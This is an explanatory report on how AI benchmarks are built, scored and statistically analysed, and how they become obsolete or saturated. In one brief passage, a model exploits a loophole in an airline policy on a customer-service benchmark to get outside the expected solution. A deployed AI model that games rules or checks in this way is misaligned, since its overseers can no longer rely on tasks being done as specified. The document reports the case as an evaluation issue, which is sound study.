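# Defining and measuring the obsolescence of AI evaluation methods

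## What an AI evaluation consists of and what it is used for

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system tasks under stated conditions and scores its answers according to a rule. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, companies consult them before choosing one, and government institutes use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, named set of tasks on which researchers compare many systems.

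Most of the systems being evaluated are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text or computer code. The most capable of them at a given date are called frontier models. They change fast, so a test that was informative one year may be of little use the next. This loss of usefulness, called obsolescence, can begin in the tasks, the conditions, the scoring, or the link between the score and the ability the test was meant to measure.

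### Items, protocol and scoring rule

A simple case is HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems from Chen, Tworek and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem, or item, consists of the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. In one item, the function must add up all the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The item includes examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the answer is 12. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions are 0 and 2, which hold 5 and 7.

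The scoring rule relies on unit tests, short checks that run the model's function on particular inputs and compare the output with the correct one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per item, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the text of the code with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same job. In their data, incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

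Besides items and a scoring rule, an evaluation has a protocol, the conditions under which the evaluator tests the model. For HumanEval, these include the wording of the prompt, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the number of attempts. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of the items with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each, when an item counted as solved if any attempt passed.

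Repeated attempts explain the jump. Codex had a 17% chance of passing the item about odd numbers in a single attempt, and a 0.5% chance on a harder item about unscrambling a string of letters. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to near certainty on the first item and about 39% on the second, because 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. Evaluators call the chance of passing in one attempt pass@1 and the chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts pass@100. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of k attempts succeed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a system that succeeds three times in four, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times running. A programmer who can test every candidate and discard the failures may care about pass@100, whereas a company that lets the system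 deal with its customers will want to know pass^k.

Not every task can be scored with unit tests. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that each have a single number as the answer. The scoring rule checks whether the model's final number matches. This check is easy to run and exact, but it also passes solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Scoring rules can also fail good solutions. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to the model. Its own model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one, but the scoring rule counted this as a failure.

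### A score belongs to a model under a protocol

A model's benchmark score depends on both the model and the test protocol, though people often speak of it as a property of the model alone. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) reported that details of the prompt could change one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. Recent models are less sensitive to wording on plain question-and-answer tests. According to *why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, the large effects now come from the software around the model and from the company whose servers run it.

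The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. A language model on its own only turns text into text. The scaffold lets it act over many steps by passing its output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, feeding the results back, shortening the record when it grows too long and ending the run. HumanEval needs almost no scaffold, but SWE-bench Pro requires one because the model has to make changes to existing software projects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own product. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, in which the choice of scaffold alone changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

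The protocol also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one attempt. Tokens are words or pieces of words. An answer to a HumanEval item takes a few lines, but the MirrorCode benchmark requires the model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Its developer Tom Adamczewski said on an Epoch AI podcast that the budget for a single run was hundreds of millions of tokens or even a billion, and that he was unsure whether models would solve the hardest tasks with a larger one.

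Because so much depends on these choices, an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at its best has to try to bring out that performance, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to tools, and having several copies of it criticise one another's answers. The institute cites research in which the gain from such techniques was comparable to that from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

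Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If the evaluator tries dozens of prompts on the same items that produce the final score, some of the improvement will be luck that does not carry over to new items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises evaluators, as a rule of thumb, to tune on 70 to 80% of the items and not look at the rest until the final run. This advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

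### How much of a score is chance

Even under one fixed protocol a score is an estimate. The 164 items of HumanEval are a sample of all the small programming problems that someone might have written, and another 164 would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model gets a share s of n items right, and each item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

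SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's observed score and the score it would get over the whole imagined population of items. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score contains that true score in about 95% of cases.

A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so its 95% range runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If a second model scores 82%, its standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard error of the gap between the two models is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

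Both models answered the same items, though, and models tend to find the same items hard, so comparing their results item by item removes some of the chance variation that comes from the choice of items. Miller recommends this wherever possible. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap in this example falls from 2.5 points to about 1.8. The 2-point lead is still not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the benchmark would need about 1,500 items for a lead of that size to be significant.

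Many benchmarks have fewer than 500 items. A score of 80% on HumanEval has a standard error of 3.1 points. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 science questions, with different prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Running every item several times reduces the noise from the model's variation between attempts, but not the noise from the choice of items. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly over the items, four attempts per item halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

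The formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes that the items are independent. In reading tests, several questions are often about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. For one such test, DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points, whereas the formula for independent items gave 0.44.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent entries in the ranking were not statistically significant.

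Differences in protocol add to sampling error, and the formula does not cover them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, such as memory, available to the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success rate was 6 points higher without resource limits than under strict ones. Anthropic advises scepticism towards any lead below 3 points on benchmarks of this kind until the setups are documented and matched.

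### What the score is evidence of

A precise score may still measure the wrong thing. The construct is the ability or tendency that an evaluator sets out to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a person's height, which one can measure directly, with mathematical reasoning or programming skill, which one has to infer from performance on tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct.

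An evaluation's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. HumanEval is good evidence that a model can write short, self-contained functions from a description, because all 164 of its items are tasks of that kind. It is much weaker evidence that the model could do a programmer's job, because that job also includes reading other people's code, finding bugs and learning what the customer wants, which HumanEval doesn't test.

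To check whether a test measures the intended construct, evaluators can compare its scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree more closely with tests of the same construct than with tests of something else. Evaluators can also compare results with performance in a realistic setting. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented some evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Evaluators can easily overlook a gap between the test and the construct when they reuse existing items. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

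### What people use evaluations for

How strict the protocol has to be, and how much error is tolerable, depends on what someone needs the finding for.

The most visible use of AI evaluations is ranking frontier models. When a new model comes out, people want to know quickly whether it is better than the others, and Adamczewski expects benchmarks to remain in use despite their flaws for as long as people want this. A ranking needs enough items on which the best models perform differently to tell a real lead from chance, and it must score all models the same way. When tasks need a scaffold, Epoch AI considers a standard one usually sufficient for comparing models, even if it does not show every model at its best.

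An evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous capability has to estimate what a skilled and malicious user could get out of the model. A low score is only as reassuring as the effort made to elicit the capability, because a model may fail due to a poor prompt rather than a lack of ability. If such a user could try many times and recognise success, the evaluation also needs a measure closer to pass@100 than to pass@1. The AI Security Institute does elicitation research for this reason in areas such as cyberattacks and criminal misuse.

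Developers also test whether a new version of a system has got worse. Anthropic calls these tests regression evaluations and holds that a system should pass nearly 100% of them, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken. Many begin as tests of what a system can do and become regression evaluations once it passes them reliably. The items no longer have to be hard, but the protocol has to stay the same across versions.

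Finally, auditors and regulators use evaluations to inform their judgments, often relying on results that somebody else produced. The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has called for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which lists third-party evaluators among the intended readers and purchasing decisions among the uses. Existing benchmarks often make an auditor's work difficult. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not allow others to replicate the results easily.

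Small departures from the standard procedure matter more in this setting. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI, because of infrastructure problems, tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 items in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the 23 missing items, the full score could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, and a regulator applying a threshold would need to know whether that whole range lies above or below it.

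## What it means for an evaluation to be obsolete

When an evaluation becomes obsolete depends on what it is used for, and researchers have not settled how to recognise that point. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks an agreed working definition even of saturation, the state in which the best models score near the ceiling and no longer differ measurably. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) found little guidance on when to stop using a benchmark. The definition below is therefore a proposal, not an established standard.

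### Building a definition

Psychologists already tie obsolescence to purpose. Their American ethics code, which *Standard 9* (2014) reproduces with a commentary, bars them from basing decisions on tests that are "obsolete and not useful for the current purpose". A separate clause bars them from relying on results that are outdated for the current purpose. A psychologist can replace an outdated result, such as a ten-year-old score from a good intelligence test, by testing the person again, but this does not help if the test itself is obsolete.

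An AI system's score can also be out of date while the test that produced it is still useful. A score from 2024 is poor evidence about a product whose developer has since replaced the underlying model. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes that every published score carry a date after which evaluators should run the test again. Ratings by crowd workers might be good for weeks and a controlled human study for months, while a mathematical proof would never expire. A score past its date would count as "uncertain, not disproved". The paper presents no data on how fast scores decay. Its dates apply to results, whereas an evaluation is obsolete only if a new result would not help either.

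An evaluation is useful as long as at least two of the results the user considers plausible beforehand would lead to different conclusions. Otherwise, there is no point in running it. An evaluation can be useful even when its result is unsurprising. When a system passes a regression test for the fiftieth time, the user learns little, but the test is still useful because a failure would have stopped the release.

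The definition also assumes that the user knows about the results of other evaluations and any flaws that a careful check of the items would have exposed at the time. Without this assumption, an old test would count as useful to anyone who had not heard of a better one.

Whether an evaluation is obsolete also depends on which models it is meant to compare. A definition should identify them by a description, such as "frontier models" or "models small enough to run on a phone", rather than by a fixed list of names. HumanEval separates the models of 2021 from one another as well today as it did then, but people usually want to rank whichever models are best at the time, and that group keeps changing.

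Finally, obsolescence implies that something was once useful and that something then changed. The change may be in the models, their training data, the methods of running them, the world that the items describe, or the other tests on offer. Put together, the definition is this:

An evaluation is obsolete at date t, for use U and models M, if its result once changed what a well-informed user would conclude but, because of later changes, no longer does.

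"Changed" here includes results that could have altered the conclusion but happened to confirm it.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a formal alternative from economics. In its model, a score is a noisy signal of an AI model's underlying quality, and the noise grows as the benchmark's validity at time t, Bₜ, falls. A separate term stands for predictable bias, which includes contamination, the inflation of scores by test items that were in the training data. The formal model captures gradual decline, which a yes-or-no definition does not. But it gives a benchmark only one validity at each date, regardless of who uses it and for which models. Its first proposition, that scores become less precise when validity declines, follows almost directly from how validity enters the model, so the reasons for the decline have to come from elsewhere.

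### Hard cases

Suppose two frontier models score 96% and 98% on the 164 items of HumanEval. The standard error of the gap is 1.9 points by the formula for independent samples, so the 2-point lead could easily be chance. If two small models score 60% and 75%, the standard error is 5.1 points, and the 15-point gap is almost three times as large. In this invented example, HumanEval is obsolete for ranking frontier models but still useful for choosing a small one, and a single validity figure would not capture both.

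A benchmark whose answer key is mostly wrong is defective rather than obsolete, because it was never useful. Most flawed benchmarks are only partly flawed, though, and their flaws can start to matter later. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. When models scored between 40% and 60%, errors at that rate would rarely have changed a ranking with wide gaps. Once models score above 90%, faulty questions may account for a large part of what they still get "wrong", and the order of the best models may depend on which errors in the answer key they happen to match. MMLU has had these errors since its release, but they became decisive as models improved. By the proposed definition, MMLU was useful for ranking frontier models and then became obsolete for that use, sooner than it would have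 without the errors.

ARC-AGI-1 is a harder case. This benchmark, run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Language models took four years to get from 0% (GPT-3 in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o in 2024), according to the foundation's co-founder, François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Akhtar and colleagues call the earlier state stagnation, meaning that the best models do not differ measurably but are still far from the ceiling. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough in model design.

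ARC-AGI-1 was not obsolete for ranking language models in 2023, because it had never ranked them well. It was ahead of its time. It was useful throughout for testing whether language models could solve unfamiliar puzzles at all, and they mostly could not. If a benchmark had separated earlier models, then stopped separating models for some years before doing so again, it would have been obsolete during those years and useful again afterwards. The definition allows for this because it refers to a date.

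Obsolescence can therefore be reversed, although evaluators may not know in advance whether it will be. Akhtar and colleagues counted ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Scores that high leave little room for a better model to stand out, though a different scoring rule might separate the models again. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) describes attempts to do this for the best models on old benchmarks by using weighted or additional metrics. Since the scoring rule is part of an evaluation, changing it creates a new evaluation from old items.

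The last case is a good test that nobody runs. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one score and weights each one by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well the benchmark separates models, how many models have results on it, and how recent those models are. A benchmark that separates models very well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, so it has almost no effect on the combined score.

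Giving little weight to a benchmark that people have stopped running is sensible when combining existing scores, because a user choosing a model today cannot use results that nobody has produced. But the benchmark is neglected, not obsolete, if running it on current models would still change what a user concludes. A weight near zero could mean that a benchmark has lost its power to separate models and needs harder items, or only that people have stopped using it and need to run it again.

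### When an old flaw comes to light

One objection to the definition is that users cannot distinguish a benchmark that has aged from one that was always defective. They stop trusting a benchmark when they learn it is unreliable, and whether the fault is new seems to make no difference to them.

The available data often cannot show whether an evaluation is obsolete. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that saturation, outdated reference answers and leaked items are nearly impossible to detect from a benchmark's overall scores. It compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro. The newer models score markedly higher, even though MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder. This shift alone does not show how much the models improved and how much the test became less effective at measuring them.

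Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that the 40 with documented quality problems were more often saturated than the other 20. The 40 were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Perhaps models exploit the faults, or perhaps people have had more time to find faults in older tests. Akhtar and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations.

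The distinction still matters because it determines which past results can be trusted. If the answer key was wrong from the start, every score since release is suspect, but if the items leaked into training data last year, scores from before the leak still stand. The distinction also affects estimates of how fast evaluations age. Counting flaws that were there from the start as ageing from the day someone finds them would make the estimate partly a measure of how hard auditors have been looking.

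Assuming a well-informed user makes it possible, in principle, to distinguish an evaluation that became obsolete from one that was flawed from the start. Such a user would have known on the day of release about any flaw that a careful check could expose, and would have discounted the result accordingly. The drawback is that this standard depends on hindsight, so a benchmark that everyone relied on in 2021 may turn out never to have been useful for what they used it for.

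Evaluators can remove the suspect items and re-score the saved answers of old and new models. If the ranking of the old models changes, the flaw already affected results when those models were new. If only the recent models' scores change, the problem appeared later. This check doesn't distinguish a leak from a flaw that only strong models run into, and it requires the models' saved answers to each item. Without them, an evaluator can conclude only that the benchmark is no longer useful and that the cause is unknown.

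### Items, versions, protocols and techniques

People who call an evaluation obsolete may mean its items, one version of the benchmark, the protocol, or the whole testing technique, and these become obsolete at different rates.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured how evaluation items age. The study ran 19 open-source models on 12 datasets of dated items and used each model's score on items from one period to predict its score on items from a later one. The prediction error grew smoothly as the items got older, with no age at which they suddenly stopped being useful. On LiveCodeBench, a continually updated benchmark of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the items went from one month old to twelve.

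In these comparisons the models stayed the same while the material changed, and their scores did not always fall. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting the citations of more recent scientific papers. In practice, this means giving recent items more weight. When scores were grouped by year, using only the latest period's score cut the average prediction error by about a third compared with averaging all past scores. For a company that wants to know how a model will do on next month's work, items lose value gradually rather than suddenly at an expiry date of the kind Gilda and Gilda propose. They become obsolete when the prediction error is larger than the company can accept.

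Items can also remain useful after a new version replaces the one they came from. The 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-2 come from ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). These tasks introduce solvers to the task format and the basic concepts, so they do not need to be hard for the best models. Scoring uses two other sets of 120 tasks each.

One version of a benchmark can be obsolete while another is still useful. In 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* described ARC-AGI-1 as more sensitive than ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation had designed with more capable future models in mind. A year later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. R&D World reports that every frontier system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. That summer, calling ARC-AGI obsolete would have been roughly right for the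 first version but wrong for the third.

Reuel and colleagues recommend that developers give a task a new version number after small repairs, such as removing faulty prompts, and release larger changes as a new version of the benchmark. Without these labels, users may compare scores from different tests that share a name.

An evaluation's protocol can become outdated even when its test items stay the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward notes that the model has chosen to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The second harness became an issue when OpenAI reported a better result for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who accepts general-purpose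 settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are clear, but rules out software built for the benchmark. The games had not changed, but it was unclear whether scores from the older setup still showed what the models could do.

The technique is the general method of testing, such as multiple choice or running code against unit tests. It usually lasts longest, because evaluators can write new items for it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 that required free text. That many multiple-choice benchmarks have aged is therefore weak evidence that multiple choice itself is obsolete. Showing that would require evidence that new, harder multiple-choice items also fail to inform the user.

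### Obsolescence and retirement

Obsolescence is a state of an evaluation, distinct from the decision to retire it. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that sets database benchmarks, has long experience with both. Its undated slide *Benchmarks have a Lifetime* warns that a good benchmark drives progress until engineers have made all the reasonable advances, after which it can encourage artificial ones.

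*TPC Benchmark Status* (Shanley, 1999) describes the retirement of TPC-D, an April 1995 test of complex database queries. Its 17 queries were fixed, so database companies learned to build structures that held all or most of each answer in advance, which let a system respond almost instantly. The results fairly represented performance for an office that runs the same reports every week, but not for an analyst who asks something new. In 1999 the TPC's members voted by the required two-thirds majority to "obsolete" TPC-D and replace it with two benchmarks, one that allowed precomputed answers and one that did not. In the terms used here, TPC-D had become obsolete for the analyst's use but was still informative for the office's, and the vote retired it for both.

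The TPC still keeps a list of "Obsolete Workloads" on its *Download Current Specs/Source* page. The list includes TPC-D and TPC-R, the successor to TPC-D that allowed precomputed answers. It also includes TPC-B, which is still used elsewhere. In MariaDB Foundation's *Bringing TPC-B Back To Life*, a developer recalls that TPC-B found about 70% of the regressions detected in nearly five years of testing at an earlier employer. TPC-B consists of a few simple banking operations, so small slowdowns show up quickly. This is one developer's recollection about one product, but it shows that a retired benchmark need not be obsolete for every use.

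Obsolete AI benchmarks often stay in use. San Joaquin and colleagues attribute this to incentives. A new benchmark breaks a leaderboard's continuity and may undermine a company's earlier claims, and the people who built the old one have reputations to protect. Akhtar and Reuel add that governments often cannot update official benchmark lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

Reuel and colleagues divide a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They would retire a benchmark if models have reached its ceiling, its task has lost relevance, or better alternatives have appeared. They say its developers should then tell users what to switch to, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired wherever its results appear. None of their 46 scoring criteria covers retirement, because they could not assess it for benchmarks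 that were still active.

### Seven criteria for deprecation

San Joaquin and colleagues define a benchmark as deprecated when evaluators stop using it, or part of it, for current and future models. They give seven criteria for deprecation and distinguish full deprecation from partial deprecation, in which someone repairs the benchmark and keeps the valid parts. The table compares their criteria with the five ways an evaluation can become obsolete: ceiling saturation, contamination, better elicitation, loss of construct relevance, and replacement by a successor.

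| Criterion | Example or explanation | Suggested deprecation | Way of becoming obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval near their ceilings | Not specified | Ceiling saturation |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked items | Partial | Contamination |
| Statistical bias | A model scores well on anomaly detection by always answering "normal" | Partial | None (defect) |
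| High annotation error rate | Errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions analysed | Depends on extent | None (defect) |
| Task obsolescence | Making words from a set of letters, as a test for reasoning models | Full | Loss of construct relevance, or saturation if models have solved the task |
| Invalidated assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text, when real applications combine several | Full | Loss of construct relevance |
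| Semantic drift | The meaning of a label changes over time | Not specified | Loss of construct relevance |

Annotation errors and statistical bias are good reasons to repair or drop a benchmark, but they are not ageing, because they are in the data from the day of release. Some cases are borderline. A mix of normal and abnormal examples that matched reality at first but no longer does would be a form of ageing. An answer that was correct when written but has since become false is also ageing, even though it looks like an annotation error today.

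Two of the five ways, replacement by a successor and better elicitation, have no counterpart among the criteria. San Joaquin and colleagues want a deprecation notice to name an alternative if there is one, but unlike Reuel and colleagues, they do not treat a better alternative as a reason for deprecation. Neither group lists better elicitation, probably because both write about benchmarks and better elicitation mainly affects the protocol. If a new scaffold doubles the scores, the evaluator has to run the same items again but should not withdraw the benchmark.

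The procedure has three phases: assessing the benchmark, writing a report that gives the reasons, a timeline and advice on how to read past results, and notifying users. Government bodies or industry panels could do this if the benchmark's developers are unwilling or have moved on, and the developers could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues sketch how the European Union's AI Office might keep lists of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. They recommend separate lists for different contexts, which fits a definition of obsolescence that is relative to a use. By their account, nobody has tried the procedure yet. Their sample reports on the coding benchmark SWE-bench describe real flaws, but the process in them is invented.

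San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds because they want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents that build up. Two panels could therefore agree that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty and still disagree about whether to deprecate it.

Specifying what an evaluation is used for can narrow that disagreement. Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on a test in which 6.49% of the items are faulty. Even if the leader got credit for every faulty item and the other model for none, those items would account for only 6.49 points of the gap, and the leader would still be ahead on the sound items. The faulty items alone could, however, produce a 3-point lead. Leaving sampling error aside, this error rate is therefore tolerable for a buyer comparing models 10 points apart but too high for one comparing models 3 points apart.

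## Ceiling saturation: when scores stop separating the best models

People call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer help them rank the best models, but they date saturation differently. Some date it from when a model reaches human level, others from when a model nears the maximum score, and others from when the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. On a single benchmark, these dates can be more than a year apart and come in any order.

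### Three definitions and their dates

Human level is a poor sign of saturation on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests for programmers. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored the released results of 145 models and found that nearly half of all runs beat the median human contestant. The contest scores still sorted the ten best models into three tiers, with no measurable difference between models in the same tier. "Human level" is also ambiguous, because it could mean matching the median contestant or the winner. All 95 models that the paper dates to 2026 matched the median contestant on at least one problem, but 73% of them did not match the winner on any.

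A near-maximum score can also come early. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, with the model scoring 99.9%. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. The benchmark still separated these two models by a wide margin, but it had almost no room left to measure anything better than Astra. Astra's score also depended on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a score of 62.7% under the benchmark's standard harness. The attainable maximum is not always 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that it is about 93% on MMLU because some of the questions are faulty.

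SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in existing software, largely stopped separating the best models before their scores neared the maximum. In September 2024 the ten best entries spanned 19.2 points and fell into three tiers, according to Dong and colleagues. From March 2025 they formed only one or two, and by September 2026 all ten scored between 76% and 80% and formed a single tier. Higher scores were still possible, since the ten entries had together solved 91% of the tasks. The benchmark would not yet count as saturated under a definition that requires near-maximum scores, even though it had largely stopped ranking the leaders about a year and a half earlier.

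The dates differ because each definition compares the best models with something different: people, the top of the scale, or each other. If several developers release models of similar ability, their scores will be close together, whether high or low. If one developer pulls far ahead, its model can reach the top of the scale while the others are still well below it.

Loss of separation matters for ranking models, but judging whether they have mastered a task requires knowing how far their scores are from the highest attainable score. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are both hard to separate and close to that maximum. They leave human level out of the definition, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. In their terms, SWE-bench Verified had stagnated by September 2026 but was not saturated.

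### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned the loss of separation into a number between 0 and 1. Their index needs only three figures from a leaderboard: the number of items n, the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅. They begin by replacing the number of items with its square root, which they call the effective size:

n_eff = √n

Then they calculate the standard error of the gap between the first and the fifth model. The formula is the usual one for two independent scores, with the effective size in place of n:

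SE_gap = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

Dividing the gap by this standard error expresses it in units of noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

The index follows from R:

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when S is at least 0.9, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below 0.01.

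Suppose the best model scores 81% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 78%. If the formula uses the square root of the number of items, 22.4, the standard error of the gap is √((0.154 + 0.172) / 22.4) ≈ 0.121, or 12.1 points. The 3-point gap then gives R ≈ 0.25 and S ≈ 0.94, which is very high saturation. If the formula uses all 500 items instead, the same scores give a standard error of 2.55 points, R ≈ 1.18 and S ≈ 0.25, which is low saturation.

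The square root is a practical choice. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts the largest ones would have had tiny standard errors and hardly any measured saturation. But the square root inflates the noise by the fourth root of n, which is 4.7 for 500 items and 10 for 10,000. Some inflation is reasonable because differences in protocol add noise, but the study does not base the size of the inflation on a measurement of that noise.

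Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this matters. When they used the full n, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they used the third-best model instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. They point out that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category and that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index can therefore support the claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but it is much weaker support for a count of saturated benchmarks. A larger n always raises R and lowers S, so that count could only fall with the full n.

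The cut-off for "high" also matters. By the conventional 95% standard, which Akhtar and colleagues give as an example, two scores differ when R exceeds 1.96. An R of 1.96 corresponds to S ≈ 0.02, far below the 0.7 at which a benchmark counts as saturated. The table lists five benchmarks that they work through and adds the values the full n would give.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R with √n | S with √n | R with full n | S with full n |
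|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

With √n, none of the five benchmarks reaches 1.96, not even Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions and an 11-point gap that Akhtar and colleagues describe as substantial separation. With the full n, the last three benchmarks in the table separate the first model from the fifth, but Math-500 and LiveBench do not. For a user who wants to rank models, this result is easier to act on than the saturation category, and it comes from the same leaderboard figures. The choice between √n and n matters most for LiveCodeBench, which counts as highly saturated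 with √n and hardly saturated with n.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

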